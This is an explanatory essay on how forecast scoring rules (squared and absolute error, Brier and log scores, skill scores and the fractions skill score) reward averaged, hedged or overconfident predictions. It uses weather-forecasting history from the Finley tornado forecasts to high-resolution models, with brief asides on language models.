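# How Scoring Rules Produce Hedged and Bland Predictions, in Weather Models and Language Models

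## What a forecast score rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasts after the event. Engineers use them to train neural networks, including weather models and the language models behind chatbots. In training, the formula is usually called the loss, and the training procedure adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the average loss over a large set of examples.

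When an outcome is uncertain, no prediction is right every time, and the scoring formula determines which prediction does best. Depending on the formula, that may be the average of several possible outcomes, a confident guess, a vague answer or an honest probability. Meteorologists have worried about this since the 1880s, first with human forecasters and lately with neural networks that predict storms that are too weak and too smooth. Language models also learn from scores, and they too sometimes guess confidently or give safe, generic answers. Whether the two cases share a cause depends on what each score rewards, which can mostly be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

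### One number from an uncertain belief

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow a 40% chance of no rain, a 30% chance of 5 mm and a 30% chance of 30 mm. This list of outcomes and their probabilities is a distribution, and the forecaster can summarise it as a single figure in several ways. The mean, which is the average weighted by probability, is 10.5 mm. The median, the value at which the running total of probability passes one half, is 5 mm. The mode, the most likely value, is 0 mm. Which of these is the best answer to "how much rain tomorrow?" depends on how the forecast is scored.

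The squared error of a forecast x is (x − y)², where y is the outcome. If y has mean m, the expected squared error is the variance of y plus (x − m)². The forecaster can't control the variance, so the forecast with the lowest expected error is x = m.

Absolute error, |x − y|, leads elsewhere. Nudging the forecast up by a small step adds that step to the error whenever the outcome lies below the forecast, and removes it whenever the outcome lies above. The nudge pays until the two chances balance, and they balance at the median. If only an exact match counts, the chance of success is simply the probability of the value the forecaster names, so the mode wins. (For a quantity that varies continuously, an exact match needs some tolerance, and the best forecast is the midpoint of the likeliest interval of that width.)

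When a score doesn't match the summary a forecaster reports, such as the mean or median, a constant guess can beat an informed forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) simulates three forecasters predicting a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and gave the true mean each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician had the best score, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist came first with 0.96, and the statistician scored 0.97. The statistician lost because the prices had a long upper tail and their median was less than half their mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gave the median scored 0.86.

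Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the score beforehand or asking them for a specific summary statistic and grading them with a score that matches it. In practice, squared error is the default, especially in meteorology. In the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, Gneiting counted 63 articles that graded forecasts by an average score, and 58 of them used squared error.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that the mean is the best forecast under every score of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is a strictly convex function. He also showed that, under mild conditions, no other kind of score has this property. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². Choosing a different φ changes how heavily particular misses count, but a forecaster who knows the distribution would still report the mean.

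### A storm over three towns

A storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of three towns, A, B and C, and leave the other two dry. The forecaster knows that the probabilities are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. The forecast has to be a map with one rainfall figure per town, and the score is the sum of the errors across the towns.

For squared error the best figure at each town is the mean there: 0.40 × 20 = 8 mm at A, 7 mm at B and 5 mm at C. The summed squared error then depends on where the storm goes:

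- Storm at A: 12² + 7² + 5² = 218
- Storm at B: 8² + 13² + 5² = 258
- Storm at C: 8² + 7² + 15² = 338

Weighting these by their probabilities gives 87.2 + 90.3 + 84.5 = 262.

An entirely dry map is always wrong by 20 mm at one town, so its squared error is 400. A map with the full storm on A is perfect 40% of the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 20 mm twice, once at A and once where the storm fell, so its expected error is 0.60 × 800 = 480. The same calculation gives 520 for a storm drawn on B and 600 for one drawn on C. If a forecaster instead picks the town at random, using the true probabilities, the expected error is 0.40 × 480 + 0.35 × 520 + 0.25 × 600 = 524. This is exactly twice 262 because the random draw adds its own variance to the equal variance of the weather.

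So squared error ranks light rain in all three towns, which never happens, as the best forecast and ranks the maps that look like real storm days as the worst.

Absolute error favors a different map. The averaged map has a total error of 12 + 7 + 5 = 24 if the storm hits A, 26 if it hits B and 30 if it hits C, for an expected error of 26.2. The map that puts the storm on A has an expected error of 0.60 × 40 = 24. The dry map has the lowest expected error, 20 in every case, because each town is more likely to be dry than wet, which makes the median rainfall at each one zero. This map is also impossible, because the storm is certain to hit one of the towns.

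| Map (mm at A, B, C) | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 5 | 262 | 26.2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| 20, 0, 0 | 480 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 20 mm on a town drawn at random | 524 | 26.2 | 0.345 |

Only exact match, in the last column, favours a map that could come true, and it does so because all three figures must be right together. If the score instead counts correct towns one at a time, the dry map always gets two out of three, while the storm on A averages 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.8, so the dry map again scores higher. Statisticians call the distribution for one town alone a marginal distribution and the distribution over whole maps a joint distribution. A score calculated town by town depends only on the marginal distributions, which don't include the fact that exactly one town gets wet.

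A score that leads to over-warning is also easy to build. If the score penalizes a millimetre of missed rain nine times as heavily as a millimetre of false rain, the best-scoring map has 20 mm in all three towns.

### Scoring the whole distribution

None of these maps conveys the three probabilities the forecaster knows, but a score can take those probabilities as the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty. S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for someone who reports the distribution P while believing Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P, which means that no other report has a lower expected penalty than reporting one's belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Some of the literature reverses the sign and treats scores as rewards, which changes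 nothing of substance. The idea comes from meteorology, where people wanted a score that forecasters could not game.

The two best-known strictly proper scores are the Brier score and the log score. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. With more than two outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences over all of them. The log score is −log p(y), the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened.

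Applied to the storm, with natural logarithms, they give these expected penalties:

| Stated probabilities for A, B, C | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 (the belief) | 0.655 | 1.08 |
| one third each | 0.667 | 1.10 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.715 | 1.16 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.200 | infinite |

Forecasters worsen their expected score by reporting probabilities that are more cautious or more confident than their actual beliefs. The Brier score has a maximum penalty, whereas the log score's penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave no chance to an event that then happens.

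The log score and the Brier score can also disagree about ordinary forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary football match that Brazil wins against Ghana. One person gave a Brazil win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%, while another gave them 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so it ranks the second forecast higher. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability was spread, and it ranks the first forecast slightly higher. Both scores are strictly proper, which guarantees that the true distribution scores best in the long run. But, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, strict propriety does not determine how two imperfect forecasts should rank.

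A score that is proper but not strictly proper may not reward forecasters for reporting their confidence honestly. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses one such score, the zero-one score, which gives full credit when the outcome forecast as most likely occurs. A forecaster who believes outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 can report 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and expect the same score, because both forecasts put A first. The forecaster therefore has no incentive either to misstate their confidence or to report it honestly. Squared error on a rainfall map similarly gives the same score to a certain 8 mm and a 40% chance of 20 mm, because both have a mean of 8 mm.

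Gneiting notes that the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, so the Brier score is squared error applied to that variable. The map's 8, 7 and 5 mm are the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 multiplied by 20, so the squared error in one table, 262, is 400 times the Brier score in the other, 0.655. The map shows a drizzle that will not fall, even though the same figures, read as probabilities, are the best forecast anyone could give.

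The same definitions apply to a machine-learning model if "belief" is replaced by the pattern in the data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on squared error moves the output toward the mean outcome for each input, while training on a strictly proper score moves it toward the whole distribution of outcomes. Minimising the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a probability model. For a single numerical quantity such as temperature, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to distributions.

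### Calibration and sharpness

A single day's outcome can prove a probability forecast right or wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 1. Over many days, one can check the forecasts' calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, anybody can forecast 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Meteorologists call this forecast climatology, the long-run frequency or average, and use it as a baseline that takes no skill.

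Climatology lacks sharpness, which for a probability forecast means how concentrated the probabilities are. Suppose a better forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a third of the days and a 10% chance on the rest, and is calibrated on both. The average Brier score falls from 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to ⅓ × 0.21 + ⅔ × 0.09 = 0.13. For Gneiting and Raftery, the goal of probabilistic forecasting is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a very sharp forecast can still be quite wrong.

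For a single map, sharpness loosely means how much realistic fine detail the map keeps. The storm on A is sharp in this sense, but the averaged map is not.

### What people mean by hedging

Meteorologists use "hedging" more narrowly than its everyday sense of leaving oneself a way out. In the talk *Playing the score*, Jolliffe cites the forecast researcher Allan Murphy's definition, under which forecasters hedge whenever their forecasts differ from their judgement. They usually do this to get a better score, so "strategic hedging" is a clearer name.

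Hedging, or forecasting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, can make a forecast look more confident. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, consider the linear score |p − y|, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and forecasts 70% has an expected penalty of 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42. Forecasting 100% lowers it to 0.30. Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by forecasting 100% whenever they believe the probability is above one half and 0% whenever they believe it is below. A strictly proper score removes this incentive as long as the forecaster's beliefs describe the conditions in which the forecasts are graded. If the distribution shifts before grading, hedging can improve the expected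 score even under a proper score, according to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025).

Murphy's definition is awkward when the forecast has to be a single value. Hardly anyone's belief about tomorrow's rain is a simple yes or exactly 8 mm, so by his definition every such forecast is a hedge. Jolliffe points out that this is the reverse of everyday hedging, because the forecast is more definite than the belief. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) describes a solution that Murphy and Harald Daan proposed in 1985. The forecaster follows a directive for converting the belief into one value, such as "forecast the event only if you think it more than 50% likely", and the score should reward following it.

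On this view, the averaged map can be an honest forecast. If the directive is to report the mean at each town, then 8, 7 and 5 mm is the correct answer, and an insurer who pays out by the millimetre over hundreds of such days would want those figures. The map misleads only readers who take it for a picture of tomorrow. It is an example of smoothing, in which the output averages over the possible outcomes and so has weaker extremes and less detail than any of them. A neural network that minimises squared error can produce the same map without misreporting anything. Calling this strategic hedging would imply that the network has a sharper forecast that it withholds, but minimising squared error doesn't require one.

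Verbal hedges such as "probably" and "I may be wrong" are a separate matter, and they can be accurate or empty. "Town A is the most likely to be hit, but the storm will more likely miss it than hit it" is hedged in the everyday sense, and it accurately describes a 40% chance. The same phrases would carry no information if they were attached to every forecast regardless of the evidence.

Blandness means generic or uninformative output, which can arise in different ways. Averaging produces the drizzle on all three towns. Choosing the most common value at each town produces the dry map. Leaving out the part that might be wrong produces "rain somewhere in the region", which is true on every storm day but doesn't help anyone in A, B or C decide whether to take an umbrella.

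## Forecasters who played the score, and the rules devised to stop them, 1884 to 2008

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He published the results that July, and they looked superb, with more than 95% of the forecasts correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

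| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could do better without studying the weather. Someone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

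Yet Finley's warnings were informative. A tornado followed 28% of them, while tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all cases. Percentage correct doesn't reflect this, because a warning raises it only when a tornado is more likely than not. It gives no credit for a well-founded 28%, much as right-or-wrong grading of a language model gives none for a well-founded "I don't know". Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin after each warning and withdrawn about half of them. He would have kept 14 hits and 37 false alarms. These forecasts would have been worse by any sensible standard, but his percentage correct would have risen to 97.4.

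The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different score in November 1884. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 28 out of 51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley had raised a false alarm, 72 out of 2,752. The result is 0.523.

| Strategy | Percentage correct | Peirce's score | Tornadoes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6 | 0.52 | 28 of 51 |
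| Half the warnings withdrawn at random | 97.4 | 0.26 | 14 of 51 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2 | 0 | 0 of 51 |
| Always "tornado" | 1.8 | 0 | 51 of 51 |

Peirce's score ranks these strategies more sensibly, but it also gives forecasters a reason to change what they say. With these frequencies, each extra hit adds 1/51 and each extra false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so a forecaster gains by warning whenever the chance of a tornado exceeds 1.8%. Under percentage correct, the same forecaster should warn only above 50%. Two forecasters with identical beliefs would therefore issue very different warnings if they were scored by different rules, and neither threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed tornado does to the people in the district.

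The argument over Finley's figures ran until 1893, and some of it concerned vagueness. Murphy recounts that a writer named Clayton pointed out in 1889 that a more specific forecast is generally more useful but less often correct. Two years later Clayton complained that verifiers who marked each forecast as simply right or wrong ignored how definite it was. Forecasters graded this way could score well by making vague forecasts.

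### Brier's score for probabilities

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that forecasters may be tempted to choose forecasts for their score, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He remarked that it is often easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He thought the problem could be avoided in one situation, when forecasters state probabilities.

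Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain. He added up the squared errors for both outcomes, so his scores are twice those of the one-outcome version, (p − y)². The ten forecasts had an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast would have been 30%, which scores 0.42, compared with 0.44 for a constant 20%. A forecaster with no skill therefore does best by giving the long-run frequency, and one who can tell wet days from dry ones does better than that.

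Brier added that forecasters who gave only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would fool only themselves. In a trial of 85 forecasts that he reported, forecasters did overstate the chance of rain. It rained on no more than half of the occasions when they had given a probability of 80% or higher.

Meteorologists disagreed about whether hedging was wrong. In a 1967 paper that Jolliffe quotes, Edward Epstein and Allan Murphy, who later wrote a history of the Finley affair, set out two maxims. One was that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The other, which went back to a 1952 panel discussion, was that a meteorologist facing a particular score can and should be expected to hedge to get the best result. Jolliffe finds both plausible, and they conflict only if the score rewards hedging, so the remedy is to pick a score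 that doesn't. Jolliffe credits the 1967 paper with defining such scores, while Jolliffe and Stephenson trace the idea of a proper score at least as far back as a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy.

### Why squared errors reward honesty

A forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is q, and who states p, expects a Brier penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and of p² with probability 1 − q. The average is

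q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q, which makes the score strictly proper.

For the linear score, |p − y|, the same average is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

This is a straight line in p, which is why the linear score pushes forecasters to the ends of the scale. The line is lowest at 100% if q is above one half and at 0% if q is below, and it is flat if q is exactly one half. For something as rare as a tornado, the best forecast under the linear score is nearly always 0%, which is Gilbert's "no tornado" strategy.

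Raising p slightly reduces the penalty if it rains and increases it if it doesn't. Under the linear score, the reduction and the increase are the same size whatever p is, so the forecaster does best by moving p all the way to 0 or 1, whichever matches the more likely outcome. Under the Brier score, the reduction is proportional to 1 − p and the increase to p, so the reduction shrinks as p rises. When the forecaster weights the reduction by q and the increase by 1 − q, the two balance exactly at p = q.

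A steeper penalty encourages too much caution. If the penalty is the cube of the distance, a forecaster who believes the probability is q minimizes the expected penalty by stating the p for which p/(1 − p) is the square root of q/(1 − q). With an 80% belief in rain, the forecaster would state 67%. So strategic hedging can make a forecast overconfident or too cautious, depending on the shape of the penalty.

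### Skill scores and a theorem about unskilled forecasts

Converting a good score into a skill score, as weather services often do, can easily spoil it. A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference such as climatology. It is usually 1 − B/R, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and R is the reference's, so it is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that only match the reference.

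In 1973 Murphy showed that such skill scores can be improper even though the Brier score they use is strictly proper. The problem is worst when each forecast's penalty is divided by the reference's penalty for the same day. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the reference always says 20%. The reference's penalty is 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one, so an error on a dry day counts 16 times as much as the same error on a wet day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% then gets the best expected score by stating about 3%.

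Murphy found that if the service first averages B and R over a whole collection of forecasts, hedging improves the score only modestly, and the score is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that a flaw remains because services usually calculate R from the frequency of rain in the sample they are grading, so every outcome changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction. In a large sample, R approaches a constant and the problem fades. A service can avoid it altogether by fixing R in advance from a separate record.

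Ideally, a score would also give the same mark to all forecasts that show no skill. Someone who says 30% every day and someone who says 50% every day both show no skill, so it seems unfair for one to beat the other. Meteorologists call a score equitable if all such constant forecasts have the same expected score. In 2008 Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a score for probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event can't be both proper and equitable.

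A strictly proper score can't give every constant forecast the same expected score. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster knows only that figure. She believes 30% every morning, so stating 30% must earn her a better expected score than stating any other probability. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a constant 30% gets 0.21, a constant 50% gets 0.25 and a constant 0% gets 0.30.

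The general proof uses two functions, S₁(p) for the penalty when the event happens and S₀(p) for the penalty when it doesn't. Someone who believes q expects (1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p). For this to be lowest at p = q, its slope must be zero there, which gives

S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p)

For the score to be equitable where the long-run frequency is b, the quantity (1 − b)S₀(p) + bS₁(p) must stay the same for every p. Its slope must then be zero everywhere, which gives

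S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −b / (1 − b)

The right-hand side of the first equation changes with p and the right-hand side of the second doesn't, so no score satisfies both. The proof covers scores that are sums or averages of separate marks for each forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the conflict extends to skill scores but had not proved it.

Given the choice, they would keep propriety. Skill would then have no single zero point, so the same forecasts could look unskilled compared with a constant climatological probability and skilled compared with probabilities drawn at random.

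### Rain probabilities in the United States

The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began issuing official probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. Each gives the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a particular place during the forecast period. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Epstein thought that probabilities would have been widely used much sooner if people, especially the meteorologists who had to issue them, had been more certain how to use and interpret them. Epstein was himself wary enough that, before seeing any results, he was willing to treat a stated 50% as meaning anything from about 20% to 80%.

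He worried more than he needed to. Wilks, citing a 1985 review by Murphy, writes that the operational forecasts had excellent calibration over many years, good enough for users to take the numbers at face value.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim found less favorable results in a larger and stricter test, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, which covered about 1.4 million Weather Service probabilities from November 2008 to October 2010. The forecasts were too low on average. For the next day in the warm season they averaged 18.9%, while it rained 22.0% of the time, and for three days ahead they averaged 15.8% against 21.9%. Most of the individual values failed the calibration test.

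There are reasons not to make too much of this. The test is severe with so many forecasts. Forecasters who say 30% on 20,000 occasions fail unless it rains on between 29.2% and 30.8% of them. The Weather Service's website did not display a 0% chance and seldom displayed 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, which would lower the averages somewhat. In their breakdown of the skill scores, telling wet days from dry ones added about ten times as much as miscalibration subtracted.

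It is hard to say how much the Brier score contributed to this. A strictly proper score removes a reason to misreport, but forecasters can't learn what 30% feels like from the scoring rule by itself, and these forecasters also had decades of feedback.

Commercial forecasters erred in the other direction. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of the channel's online forecasts for 42 US locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. In the warm season, the same-day forecasts gave an average 26.2% chance of rain, and it rained 17.6% of the time.

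The audience may have determined how forecasts were scored. A viewer who gets soaked after a dry forecast is probably angrier than one who carried an umbrella for nothing, and a broadcaster depends on its viewers. Suppose viewers weight the squared error on wet days k times as heavily as on dry days. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is q then scores best by stating kq/(kq + 1 − q), and a k of about 4.3 turns a belief of 5.5% into a forecast of 20%.

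But the same weight would turn a belief of 40% into a forecast of 74%, whereas Bickel and Kim found that the same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. A uniform dislike of surprise rain therefore doesn't fit their data. The bias could still come from the audience if viewers read every low number as "dry" and complain only when a "dry" day turns wet.

Bickel and Kim offer a more mundane explanation. The channel's forecasters changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry, and it seems to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

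The channel also avoided 50%. In its forecasts for eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance 95 times. Human forecasters rarely changed the forecasts beyond six days, so this pattern came mainly from the computer guidance. By 2008 to 2010 the wet bias had shrunk, and the channel's next-day forecasts averaged about 2 percentage points too high, down from 3. The Weather Service still had better skill scores.

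### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers mostly review forecasts after a disaster, when they ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulation to show how this affects a good forecaster. One third of the variance in the simulated outcome is predictable, and the rest is chance. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An uninformed forecaster always reports the long-run average, zero. An "extremist" knows what the perfect forecaster knows but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

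| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all 10,000 cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst. On the extreme cases alone, the extremist wins.

This happens because an extreme outcome usually needs luck as well as favourable conditions, and nobody can forecast the luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is closer, at 1.17 too high. A reviewer who picks cases for their high outcomes has picked days when luck raised the outcome, and an honest forecast will seem too cautious on those days.

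Finley's table shows the same problem. A reviewer who looked only at the 51 tornadoes would give Finley 28 out of 51 and would give full marks to someone who forecast a tornado every time, because the review would leave out that forecaster's 2,752 false alarms. The problem also affects probability forecasts. On tornado days alone the Brier penalty is (1 − p)², so the best forecast is always 100%, and a strictly proper score is no longer proper.

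Forecasters can face severe pressure. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues see no obvious fix for single-number forecasts. For probability forecasts, they recommend proper scores that put extra weight on extremes. The simplest version is to ask every day for the chance that the outcome will exceed some high threshold, then average the Brier score over all days, including the quiet ones. It is also safe to group cases by what the forecaster said, for example by counting how many of the 80% warnings came true.

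### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Much of the disagreement since 1884 arose because people meant different things by a "good" forecast. Murphy (1993) separates three meanings in *What is a good forecast?*. Consistency is how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality is how closely forecasts match what happened, and value is the benefit people get from acting on the forecast.

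A forecast can have one of these without the others. A badly informed forecaster who reports sincere beliefs is consistent but will forecast poorly. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Finley's warnings had some quality, but after 1886 a ban on the word "tornado" in Signal Corps forecasts kept them from the public, who could therefore get no value from them.

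A strictly proper score ties consistency to quality, since forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It doesn't tie either to value, which depends on the user. Wilks describes the simplest case, in which someone can pay a cost C to avoid a possible loss L. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. If covering a building site costs $100 and rain would do $1,000 of damage, the builder should cover it when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the cover costs $600, the threshold rises to 60%.

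A forecast of 30% is useful to both builders, while a plain "rain" or "no rain" is useful to only one, because the forecaster has already chosen a threshold for everyone. Murphy, whom Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, called the common practice of ignoring uncertainty an extreme form of inconsistency that generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value.

Deliberate exaggeration is sometimes defensible when users need a yes-or-no forecast. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where missing an event is so serious that forecasters may be right to forecast fog too often. If forecasters give an honest probability instead, the airport can choose its own threshold for acting, and an airline with different costs can use the same number.

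## Misplaced storms and the fractions skill score, 1995 to 2026

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the wind, temperature and moisture in each one change. If the boxes are 36 km wide, most thunderstorms fit inside one, and the model can represent only their average effect. As computers became faster, meteorologists made the boxes smaller. The forecast maps began to show storms and rain bands much like those on radar, but these maps often scored worse than coarser ones.

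In *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?* (2001), Mass, Ovens and colleagues compared forecasts for western Washington State at grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km. The rain scores improved from 36 to 12 km and then generally fell from 12 to 4 km, partly because the 4 km model produced too much rain on the windward slopes of the mountains. But in their 2002 journal article, Mass and colleagues described a case in which the 4 km forecast had more realistic structures and amplitudes, yet a small timing error kept the usual scores from reflecting this. They argued that finer grids might be more useful than simple scores suggested, and that verifiers needed new methods.

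A small timing error matters so much because the usual scores compare forecast and outcome one place at a time. In the earlier example of a storm that will hit one of three towns, a map with the storm on the wrong town had twice the squared error of a dry map, because it was wrong both where it put the rain and where the rain fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. (A score for factual claims can do the same thing if it counts a wrong date both as a false statement and as a missing true one.)

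Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024) point out in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* that once a storm is in the wrong place, point-by-point scores are also insensitive to how far off it is. Modellers could therefore halve their location errors and see no improvement in the score.

A coarse model can benefit from the double penalty just by leaving out fine detail, even if it doesn't forecast a dry day. *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, by the verification working group JWGFVR, illustrates this with a large, slow wave that has a smaller ripple on top. The coarse model has only the large wave, while the fine model has both but misplaces the ripple. The coarse model has the smaller root-mean-square error when the ripple is off by more than about a fifth of its wavelength. For a pure sine wave, the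 break-even point is one sixth. If rain bands are 60 km apart, a fine model that misplaces them by more than about 12 km would have a smaller error if it left them out.

One response was to measure the misplacement directly. Hoffman and colleagues (1995), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, divided forecast error into the part removed by moving the forecast map to fit the observed one, the part removed by changing its amplitude, and a remainder. Hoffman (1998), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis*, applied the idea to a severe storm on the US East Coast in March 1993. A forecast made 60 hours ahead had put the storm's centre too far to the west-northwest, with a pressure about 30 hPa too high. Smoothly shifting the pressure map and correcting its values removed 88% of the squared error across the Northern Hemisphere.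 Hoffman wanted measures of skill that agreed better with people's judgement of a forecast.

Shifting works well for one big storm, but with scattered showers it is harder to match forecast showers to real ones. Neighbourhood methods avoid this matching by checking whether roughly the right weather occurred nearby. Ebert's *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* explains that these methods define "right" differently. One method compares only the average forecast and observed rainfall over a larger area. The fractions skill score (FSS) instead compares the forecast and observed frequency of events, such as cells with more than 4 mm of rain.

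### How the fractions skill score works

Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean of the UK Met Office described the score in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (2008). The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 mm. On both the forecast map and the radar map, mark each cell 1 if the rain reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
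2. Choose a neighbourhood width. Around every cell, find the share of marked cells in a square of that width. Call this share F on the forecast map and O on the radar map.
3. Add up the squared differences over the whole map and calculate

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

The denominator is the largest squared error that these shares could produce, which is the error when the forecast and observed areas don't overlap. So a perfect forecast scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. The verifier then repeats the calculation for wider neighbourhoods to see how the score changes with scale.

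A single row of cells shows how the FSS treats a near miss. Rain falls in cell 5, and the model forecasts it in cell 6. At width 3, the observed share is one third in cells 4, 5 and 6, and the forecast share is one third in cells 5, 6 and 7. The shares differ only in cells 4 and 7, so the squared errors sum to 2/9. The largest possible sum is 6/9, so the FSS is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

| Neighbourhood width | Squared error of shares, one cell off | Squared error of shares, dry forecast | FSS, one cell off | FSS, dry forecast |
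|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

At width 1, the near miss has twice the squared error of the dry forecast, but both have an FSS of 0. At the wider settings, the near miss has a lower squared error and a higher FSS. The dry forecast scores 0 at every width because its error is always the largest possible.

If a forecast misplaces a narrow feature by d cells, its FSS is 1 − d/w for any neighbourhood width w of at least d. A forecast that puts a storm 10 cells off therefore reaches 0.5 when the neighbourhood is 20 cells wide. Because the score depends on d, the FSS distinguishes a near miss from a distant one, unlike squared error.

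Roberts and Lean also proposed that a forecast becomes useful at a score of 0.5 + f/2, where f is the share of the map with observed rain above the threshold. This score is halfway between a perfect score and f, the score of a random forecast at the scale of a single cell. For rare events the useful score is close to 0.5, and a misplaced rain band reaches it when the neighbourhood is about twice as wide as the displacement.

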